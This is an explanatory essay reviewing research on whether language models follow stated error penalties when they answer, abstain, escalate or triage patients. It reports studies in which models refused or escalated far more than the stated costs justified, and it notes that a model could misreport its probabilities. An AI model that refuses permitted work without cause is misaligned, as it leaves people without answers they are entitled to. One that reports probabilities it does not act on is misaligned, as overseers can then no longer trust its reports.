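Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model has a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of 60 easy questions and a 60 per cent chance on each of 40 hard ones, and it can tell which are which. If it answers everything, it gets 81 right and 19 wrong on average. If it answers only the easy questions, it averages 57 right and 3 wrong. The table shows the expected scores.

| Confidence target | Penalty per error | Answers everything | Answers only easy questions | Follows the target |
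|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81 | 57 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62 | 54 | 62 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −90 | 30 | 30 |

Neither policy is best in all four rows, so a model can get the best score every time only if the test states its target, which lets the model switch between them. Stating the target also means developers don't have to agree on how bad an error is, which depends on the application. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading stays objective even if the targets are arbitrary or random. They want to add targets to established tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software patches, because another specialised test would have little effect while the main ones still reward guessing.

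They call the ideal behaviour behavioural calibration, meaning that at every stated target, the model answers when its probability of being right is above the target and abstains when it is below. (The paper's definition has the model abstain when the probability is "greater than the target", evidently a slip.) Unlike ordinary calibration, this doesn't require the model to state a probability. Testers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets. The model can also give a less specific answer instead of abstaining. Asked for someone's birthday with a target of 0.9, it might say "in autumn" rather than guess a date.

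This argument shows which behaviour would score best, but not that any model behaves that way. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model that does.

### How far abstention moves

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families on multiple-choice questions with four options, both with and without telling them the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one setting, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 8 and a refusal scored zero, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 89 per cent confident. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models could have scored zero by refusing every question, but they averaged −3.66 points per question when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and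 −3.47 when it did.

Wu and colleagues also tried an extreme case in which a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could only lose points, but the models refused just 6 to 42 per cent of the GPQA questions. They also made the opposite mistake, refusing some questions when there was no penalty for errors.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports a larger test called RiskEval, with ten later models and penalties of up to 100 points. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, the school mathematics set GSM8K, and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Abstention barely changed with the penalty, even at 100 points, where a model should be 99 per cent sure before it answers. The models' stated confidence barely changed either, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. Telling the models to use their confidence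 made little difference.

With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. GPT-5 mini's average confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was 67 per cent when penalties were high. At that confidence, answering earns 0.67 × 1 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should abstain.

The researchers also applied this rule to each model's stated confidence and calculated the score the model would have received. To compare scores across penalties, they divided each score by 1 plus the penalty, so a wrong answer scores between −0.91 and −0.99 and an abstention still scores 0. These are the results for three of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

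| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule raised the scores of all ten models, but none scored above zero, so abstaining on every question would have done better. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched its stated confidence more often than any other model's, but it still scored badly. Its confidence was so inflated that it often exceeded the threshold, which made answering consistent with that confidence. A model can therefore look consistent simply because it is overconfident.

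RiskEval's prompt gave the penalty but not the threshold, so the models had to work out the 91 per cent themselves. Kalai and colleagues' wording includes both. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that wording on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention t points and a wrong answer 0. This scoring creates the same incentives as a penalty, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer.

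These models did abstain more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. Having each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the answers inconsistent improved the scores at every target. So the models could have produced useful evidence about which answers to withhold, but they didn't fully use it when they answered only once.

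### Which step goes wrong

A low score doesn't show whether a model misjudged its chance of being right or ignored the threshold. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the question with a pure gamble that had four choices and the same points, so the models had no confidence to estimate. In the version where playing could only lose points, refusals rose from 6–42 per cent to 93–99 per cent, so the models could weigh gains and losses when that was the whole task.

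Splitting the task into separate prompts helped for the same reason. The model answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 points, GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave −3.29, no better than stating the scoring rule alone. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did much better with separate prompts, though their scores stayed below zero.

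Without separate prompts, models often did not calculate the expected score. One model was 95 per cent confident in its answer but argued against giving it because "the potential loss outweighs the potential gain". The expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, so it should have answered. Separate prompts had a drawback when the penalty for errors was small, because models still refused some questions on which even a random guess would have earned points on average. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases.

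An experiment on Gemma 3 27B also provides direct evidence that internal confidence affects abstention. Kumaran and colleagues measured how the model's internal activity differed between questions where it strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions. At the strongest settings, the model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when they pushed it towards low confidence and 7 per cent when they pushed it towards high confidence.

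This is compatible with RiskEval's results, which relied on models' stated confidence. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, stated confidence correlated only weakly with confidence calculated from the model's answer probabilities, and each helped predict abstention. A model may therefore act on an internal signal that its stated confidence reflects poorly.

But a model can use its confidence without applying the threshold in the prompt. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than T per cent confident, it abstained more as T rose, but it was too cautious. Their fitted model gives the value of T at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain:

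T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80 per cent confidence, this gives GPT-4o an even chance of answering when T is about 46, although the instruction implies 80. When T was 80, the model needed almost 99 per cent confidence to have an even chance of answering.

GPT-4o was too cautious here, while the models in RiskEval were not cautious enough. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to rate its confidence before deciding, and they described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more attractive than scoring zero. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions in an earlier phase, so their results cover only models that were already willing to abstain.

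*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) also told models the probability that their answer was right. It tested twelve versions of four small open models, showing each its own answer with a stated probability and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 0.7, for example, the model should give the answer when the target is 0.5 and withhold it when the target is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following this rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the average was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained no actual question.

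Moon and Wu and colleagues both found that models handle the stakes better in the abstract than when they have a real question to answer. In Moon's tests, two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more strongly when given the probability, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the target hardly changed how often they abstained.

### Abstaining more without following the penalty

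Prompts can make models abstain more, and sometimes on questions where they should. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that asked for the model's confidence, announced the points for each outcome, and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability p of being right satisfies p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7.

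On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure, GPT-5 mini answered 97 per cent of questions when the prompt contained only the question, and 53 per cent of its answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56 per cent, and 36 per cent of those answers were wrong. Zong and colleagues then made the model guess after each abstention, and found that it had withheld 64 per cent of its wrong answers but only 19 per cent of its right ones.

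I-CALM looks less effective when scored by the announced points. With it, GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by abstaining every time. A simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain would have earned about 0.45, because the model then answered only 29 per cent of questions and got 78 per cent of those right. Zong and colleagues consider so few answers impractical, which suggests that the announced points undervalue answers. The simple instruction was also unreliable, since it made Llama 3 8B abstain on almost every question.

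The size of the penalty hardly affected how many wrong answers GPT-5 mini withheld. In a version without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, which moves the threshold for answering from 0.7 to above 0.99. The model withheld 48 per cent of its wrong answers at the lower penalty and 47 per cent at the higher one. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40, it withheld 78 per cent. With that reward, abstaining always scores higher than answering, but the model still gave 68 per cent of its correct answers. It seems to have responded to encouragement to abstain without calculating when abstaining was worthwhile.

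Moon separated these two effects by adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to a prompt based on Kalai and colleagues' wording. The table shows the share of 500 factual questions on which models abstained.

| Model | Extra line | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve small models | No | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the twelve small models | Yes | 93% | 91% | 92% |
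| Qwen3-14B | No | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | No | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 38% | 40% | 41% |

The extra line had a large effect, but the target had almost none. The small models had little room to abstain more once their abstention rates were above 90 per cent, but Phi-4 had plenty, and its rate changed by only about 3 points. Without the line, the small models abstained slightly less as the target rose, when they should have abstained more. Some also declined a question at one target and answered it at a higher one. These reversals affected 1 to 40 per cent of questions, depending on the model.

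Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the target did. At a target of 0.75, the small models abstained on 35 per cent of questions with one paraphrase of the rule and 10 per cent with another. When the prompt allowed them to abstain but gave no target, they abstained on 55 per cent.

With the extra line, the small models answered few questions but got more than 80 per cent of those right. That is sensible for a target of 0.75 but far too cautious for 0.5, since they got 35 to 61 per cent of questions right when they had to answer them all. A deployer who saw only the 91 per cent abstention rate at 0.75 might conclude that the models were following the target, but they would have abstained about as often at any other target.

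These studies may understate what the strongest current models can do, because none includes a model released after March 2026. Moon's tests date from November 2026, but their largest model has 32 billion parameters. The four leading models from 2025 at least moved in the right direction, and Yamin and colleagues' triage tests, which include newer models, gave better results. A deployer can check its own model by running the same questions with penalties of 1 and 9 points. The model should abstain more often at 9 points, and it should not answer any question at 9 that it declined at 1.

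## Recovering the error tradeoff a model applies from its decisions

Comparing a model's abstention rates at two penalties shows whether it responds to the stated penalty, but not which tradeoff it applies. A deployer can estimate that tradeoff with the method Teitcher used on mock jurors, which takes a probability and a decision for each case and finds the cost ratio that best explains the decisions. This method is better suited to language models than to people. Teitcher's participants estimated the probability of guilt just after giving a verdict and may have adjusted one to fit the other. A model can give its probability in one conversation and its decision in another, without access to the first.

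### From choices to a cost ratio

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, apply the method in three steps. They describe a case to the model and ask only for a probability, without mentioning costs. In a separate conversation, they describe the same case and ask for a decision. After many cases, they fit a logit model, which economists use to analyse choices. It assumes that the decision-maker usually picks the option with the lower expected cost, but sometimes doesn't, especially when the two costs are close.

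For the shop's agent, refusing a claim has an expected cost of c_FN × p and refunding it has an expected cost of c_FP × (1 − p). If q is the chance that the agent refunds, the logit model is

ln[q / (1 − q)] = [c_FN × p − c_FP × (1 − p)] / β

where β measures how erratic the choices are. The right side can be rewritten as a + b × p, with a = −c_FP / β and b = (c_FP + c_FN) / β, which is the regression Teitcher used. Teitcher's formula for the threshold, −a / b, then gives c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), the usual decision threshold.

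Suppose the shop runs 500 old claims through its agent, with these results.

| Agent's probability that the claim is valid | Claims | Refunded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 88 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 98 |

The best fit has a at about −14 and b at about 20, so the threshold is 0.7. Dividing 0.7 by 0.3 shows that the agent treats a wrong refund as about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If the shop had told it that a wrong refund was four times as bad, the threshold should have been 0.8, and the agent would be too willing to refund, given its own probabilities.

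The shop did not need to know which claims were really valid. This makes the method easy to use, but a good result doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate. An agent could apply the four-to-one ratio perfectly and still lose money because it can't recognise a false claim.

### What the choices leave open

The fit gives the ratio of the costs but not their dollar amounts. In the example, c_FP is 14β and c_FN is 6β, so costs of $14 and $6 with β at $1 predict the same choices as costs of $70 and $30 with β at $5. Researchers therefore set β to 1 and report only ratios. If the agent can also escalate, the same method gives a second ratio, such as the cost of escalating relative to that of a wrong refund.

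A recovered ratio also reflects both how bad an outcome is and the agent's attitude to risk. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models a series of contracts to accept or decline and found their choices approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The analysis allowed the value of extra money to depend on how much a model had already earned. Under that assumption, the threshold for accepting a contract can change during a run even if the payoffs stay the same, and a single cost ratio would not show this.

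Extreme ratios are hard to measure. If a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, a model should refer any patient whose risk is above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. If the model instead starts referring patients at 2 per cent, the recovered ratio is 49, less than half the ratio requested, even though the threshold is off by only about one percentage point. Near a ratio of one, the same error would barely change the recovered ratio.

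### Whether the reported probability drives the decision

The method assumes that a model acts on the probability it reports. Suppose the shop's agent reports every probability 0.1 higher than the one it acts on. Its real threshold of 0.7 then looks like 0.8, and the recovered ratio is 4 instead of 2.3, so the shop would wrongly conclude that the agent was following its instructions.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two ways to test this assumption. One checks whether a decision adds information about the truth once the reported probability is known, which it should not if the assumption holds. Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent risk for two groups of patients but diagnoses only the first group as ill. If a larger share of the first group than of the second turns out to be ill, the decisions contain information that the reports left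 out. All 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks failed this test. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, compared with 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and the two versions of GPT-5.

The other test is whether a higher reported probability makes a model more likely to choose the action suited to illness. Nine combinations clearly passed, six gave results consistent with no change over part of the range, and one clearly failed. Even a model that passed both tests could be deliberately misreporting its probabilities.

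Newer models give more reason for confidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions per case about kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and the results of social science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the remaining answers combined when used to predict a model's other answers. It predicted the weaker models' answers much less well.

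Recovering the tradeoff is also harder for models that reason before answering, because the probability a model gives in one conversation may differ from the one it reached when it made its decision in another. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half the variation in their probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning they had followed.

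Averaging repeated answers helps with this kind of random variation. In *Revealed Preferences*, Yamin and colleagues found that averaging five reported probabilities changed the recovered ratios by less than 2 per cent. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10 per cent changed the ratios by at most 2.5 per cent. These checks don't address a consistent bias like the refund agent's extra 0.1, which averaging would not remove.

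Stating costs may also change the model's probability estimate. When Yamin and colleagues included costs in the question about probability, DeepSeek R1's answers differed from its usual ones by 0.16 and Llama's by 0.22, compared with about 0.1 when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. They therefore left costs out of that question, but the model still receives them when it decides. If the costs change its estimate of the risk then, the method will record that as a change in the tradeoff.

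*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tests this problem more cleanly in code review. It gives models warnings of known reliability and varies the stated cost of accepting a bad change. If the probability of a fault is 50 per cent before the warning and the warning is 80 per cent reliable, the probability after the warning is 80 per cent, whatever the cost. If a model's estimate shifts when only the cost changes, the shift is therefore an error.

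### Four diagnosis tasks

The *Revealed Preferences* study, from May 2026, used the same four models and medical tasks as the tests of reported probabilities. The models were GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They read short patient descriptions and judged whether each patient had structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic. They could also defer the diagnosis. When no costs were stated, some models deferred almost every time, so their recovered deferral costs were close to zero.

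Yamin and colleagues also asked each model how bad a false positive, a false negative and a deferral were relative to one another. The models' answers generally exaggerated how much worse a missed diagnosis was, compared with the ratios recovered from their decisions. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best choice under different weightings of these outcomes.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs recovered from its decisions | Recovered costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
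|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The recovered costs have an advantage here because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. The question about costs was also about what they "should be" in a system to support doctors, so a model could give a reasonable answer about hospital policy without describing its own behaviour. Still, a deployer who asks an agent this kind of question should not assume that the answer describes the agent's behaviour.

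Giving a model its own earlier probability made its decisions more consistent, as the last column shows, but also changed its tradeoff. The models became more decisive, as if they now considered deferring worse. The same happened when Yamin and colleagues supplied the correct probabilities. They had predicted how much this would reduce losses if the models' tradeoffs stayed the same, but the predicted reductions correlated weakly and negatively with the actual ones (−0.26). When they accounted for the change in tradeoff, the correlation rose to 0.75. A deployer who gives an agent better probabilities should therefore check its tradeoff again.

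The researchers then put specific costs in the prompt and measured how far each recovered ratio moved towards the target on a logarithmic scale. If a model starts with a ratio of 2 and the target is 8, a new ratio of 4 is halfway there, 16 overshoots and 1 is in the wrong direction. They counted a result as on target if it covered between 80 and 120 per cent of the distance, or a ratio between about 6 and 10.6 in this example.

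The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was on target most often, but moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved the wrong way in 25 per cent and was the most likely to move too little. Llama was the most likely to overshoot. DeepSeek R1 moved the wrong way most often, even though it is a reasoning model.

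### The test of ChatGPT Health

The more favourable evidence comes from the emergency-triage study of July 2026, which began with a worrying result about a consumer product. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

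These 64 cases were variations on only four descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In a separate set of 128 textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, the service never recommended too little care. The finding that the service identified 48 per cent of emergencies therefore reflects one difficult asthma case more than emergencies in general.

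The service's explanations show that it had detected the danger. In an asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. An explanation like this doesn't show whether the service underestimated the risk or required too much certainty before sending someone to hospital.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the service recommended a doctor's appointment in 83 of 128 cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home, so it does not seem to have a general tendency to save medical resources. Its errors could reflect a specific tendency to avoid recommending the emergency department, or a tendency to avoid both ends of the scale. The researchers' interpretation is closer to the second.

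According to Pulse, a British news site for doctors, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test required the service to choose a letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. Follow-up work, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), reports that forced choices made GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models, but not two Claude models, worse at handling an asthma emergency.

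### Default tradeoffs in emergency triage

Yamin and colleagues reused these patient descriptions in the July study. They tested two GPT models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini), two Claude models (Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) and two DeepSeek models (V4 Pro and V4 Flash), each at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations. They recovered the tradeoffs from all 1,248 case variants, including many where doctors were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department. They could include these cases because the method compares each model's decisions with that model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need a correct answer.

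When the prompt didn't specify how bad each error was, the ratios recovered from the models' decisions all implied that a missed emergency was worse than an unnecessary referral. But the ratios ranged from moderate to strong and changed with the level of reasoning. A hospital that switched models, or turned down the reasoning setting to save money, could change its triage policy without meaning to.

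A model can apply a ratio that favours safety and still make unsafe decisions. On the full set of cases, the paper reports that GPT-5-mini identified only 42 per cent of emergencies, with 8 per cent false alarms. The model could still be applying a cautious ratio if it underestimates risk. Suppose a model reports a 10 per cent risk for patients whose real risk is 50 per cent, and refers anyone it rates above 15 per cent to hospital. Its threshold implies that a missed emergency is 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, yet it refers none of these patients because the low threshold offsets only part of the error in its probabilities.

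Some differences between models have little to do with tradeoffs. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4.7 per cent of its answers and too much in 5.3 per cent. The rates were 9.3 and 6.7 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3 and 7.3 per cent for Grok 4.1. If the models differed only in threshold, those that made more errors of one kind should have made fewer of the other. Both rates rose together, so the gap looks more like a difference in ability, although the differences in excessive care were not statistically significant.

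### How closely models follow stated costs

In the main part of the July study, Yamin and colleagues stated the cost of each error in the prompt and told the models to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. They used seven cost ratios, ranging from a missed emergency being 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral to the reverse.

GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely at every level of reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the two DeepSeek models did so across most of the range when they could reason first, but without reasoning their recovered ratios hardly changed. The two Claude models' ratios changed in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but not by enough, especially at the extremes. Extreme ratios are hard to measure because a small difference in the threshold has a large effect, which could explain part of the shortfall.

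Across models and stated ratios, generally 80 to 100 per cent of decisions matched the rule of referring a patient whenever the model's own probability estimate exceeded its recovered threshold. The models were therefore mostly applying a consistent policy, even when it was not the one in the prompt.

Stating the threshold directly worked about as well as stating the costs. Yamin and colleagues tested five thresholds between 0.09 and 0.91, and models that reasoned first generally followed them. Most models that did not reason first kept using low thresholds even when told to use high ones. Converting a cost ratio into a threshold therefore does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since giving models the threshold did not fix the weaker configurations.

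Smolin and Wilder found a similar pattern when they expressed the same tradeoff as a threshold, a cost ratio and a bet. For example, a threshold of 20 per cent means that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, which is equivalent to a bet that gains four points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Of the three models whose thresholds they illustrate, GPT-5.6 Terra was the closest to the requested thresholds. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B followed them less well and were more affected by the framing. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the action was a bet, which the researchers note could be a form of risk aversion. They tested only thresholds of one third or lower, so their results do not show whether the models would follow an instruction to be very sure before acting.

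GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, performed much better when told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. With reasoning, it identified roughly 50 per cent more emergencies in the original set of 576 cases, without making more unnecessary referrals. Changing the threshold alone would normally produce at least a few more unnecessary referrals, so the instruction may also have made the model use its own probabilities more consistently. But this set contains the same 64 emergencies based on four descriptions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

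Yamin and colleagues are cautious about applying this result to the product, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt or safeguards. GPT-5-mini's decisions most resembled the published ones, but a different threshold does not explain all the emergencies that the service missed. The service may not have applied any single tradeoff consistently, in which case a clearer instruction about how to weigh errors would solve only part of the problem.

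The study also recommends stating priorities in ordinary language, but its own prompt gave numerical costs, asked the model to minimise expected cost, and included the line "You have decision analysis training". A hospital that only told a model to take missed emergencies seriously should not expect the same results.

### Why triage looks better than abstention

These results seem hard to reconcile with RiskEval, where even large penalties barely changed how often models abstained. Both studies tested GPT-5 mini, so better models cannot fully explain the difference.

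In triage, the model estimates the risk to a patient and chooses between two useful recommendations, whereas in an abstention test it judges whether its own answer is right and decides whether to withhold it. Models may have learned in training that a question calls for an answer, and either triage recommendation provides one. Wu and colleagues' gambles support this explanation, because models that rarely refused real questions almost always declined a bet they could only lose.

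The prompts also differ. RiskEval gave a penalty and left the model to work out how to use it, while the triage prompt stated both costs and named the calculation. This difference could matter a great deal, because Moon and Kumaran and colleagues found that small changes in an instruction can affect abstention more than the stated target does. No study has yet tested abstention in the same models with the triage wording, which would show how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

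Newer models and reasoning explain some of the remaining differences. Liu and colleagues' diabetes test used models from 2024 that had to answer immediately, and only two of twelve combinations passed the mirror test. The small models in the triage study had similar results when they could not reason. GPT-5.4 did well even with minimal reasoning, while DeepSeek R1 often moved the wrong way in the May study despite reasoning first. Reasoning therefore helps some models, but it isn't always necessary or sufficient.

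The two studies by Yamin and colleagues also differ in ways that favour the later one. The models in the May study were older, and they could defer, so they had to weigh three costs instead of two. Deployed agents can usually hand a case to someone else, so their task is more like the one in May. A shop that wants to know whether its agent follows a four-to-one ratio would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of the shop's own claims, with escalation available, than from the triage results.

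## Acting or escalating during a task

An agent that settles a refund claim may look up the order, write to the courier and change the customer's record before it issues a payment. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that the agent chooses between acting and asking at each of these steps. When it calls a tool, sends a reply or saves a change, it has in effect decided not to escalate. This choice is easy to overlook because an agent that goes ahead leaves no sign that it could have asked.

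Their rule, explained earlier, sets the threshold for acting at 1 minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost. In experiments, they measured the threshold that models use when nobody states those costs, then tried to change it with prompts and training.

### The thresholds of eight models

The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families on records of real decisions. The cases covered whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether people judged Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human.

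A model may escalate often because it is cautious or because it estimates that it is likely to be wrong. To separate these causes, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to each case giving the accuracy of a simple prediction, for example that the lender approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then found the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column converts that threshold into a tradeoff.

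| Model | Implicit threshold | Escalations that one error is worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite number |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite number |

The thresholds above 100 per cent come from fitting a straight line to the results. These two models escalated so often that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50 per cent even at complete certainty.

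Larger models were not consistently more cautious. The larger Qwen model required much more certainty than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini acted on predictions barely better than chance, while the smaller GPT-5-nano required 91 per cent certainty. None of these thresholds is wrong, since the prompt did not say how bad each kind of error would be, but switching models would change the tradeoff, as in emergency triage.

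The researchers also removed the added sentence, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If a model then escalated as often as it had at a stated accuracy of 85 per cent, they took 85 per cent as that estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Some errors cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80 per cent was close to its actual 78, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. Confidence did not predict caution. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, at 97 per cent, and also one of the two highest thresholds.

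### Stating the ratio and teaching the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75 per cent. The table shows how often each model made the better choice at that ratio. GPT-5-mini cannot turn reasoning off completely, so "no" for that model means the minimum reasoning setting.

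| Cost ratio stated | Reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Yes | No | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| No | Yes | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it had the ratio and could reason about it. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its choices got no better. GPT-5-mini improved with either the ratio or reasoning, and improved most with both. The runs with reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so those figures are less precise. Even in the best result, about one choice in eight was wrong, although the prompt gave both the ratio and the accuracy and the model only had to compare the accuracy with 75 per cent.

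Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, worked much better. The examples showed the model how to take the accuracy from the added sentence, subtract it from 100 per cent to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1, the cost of escalating. At 91 per cent accuracy, a ratio of 4 gives 0.36, so the model should act, while a ratio of 20 gives 1.8, so it should escalate. After training on three of the four types of case, with ratios from 2 to 50, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 98 to 100 per cent of the time. It made no mistakes on the films, the type left out of training.

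When the researchers removed the sentence that gave the accuracy, the trained model's score fell to about 84 per cent. It still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. At a ratio of 50 this did no harm, because the threshold is 98 per cent and the model escalated whichever figure it invented. At a ratio of 4 the invented figure nearly always led it to act, and it chose correctly only 48 to 68 per cent of the time. The training had taught it to apply a tradeoff to a probability that someone supplies. A refund agent has no such probability unless the shop builds a tool to provide one, or uses other training methods to improve the agent's own estimate.

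### Tolerance per action and per task

Suppose a shop accepts a 1 per cent chance of error in each action. If errors are independent, the chance of completing a 50-action task without error is 0.99^50, or 60.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is 39.5 per cent. To reduce that to 5 per cent, the shop would have to limit the chance of error in each action to 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1 per cent.

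| Actions in the task | Chance of an error at 1% per action | Limit per action for 5% per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.03% |

An instruction to be "99 per cent sure" therefore needs to specify whether it applies to an action or a task. The two readings also imply very different tradeoffs between errors and questions. Under the escalation rule, a 99 per cent threshold means treating an error as 100 times as bad as a question to a human, and a 99.9 per cent threshold means treating it as 1,000 times as bad.

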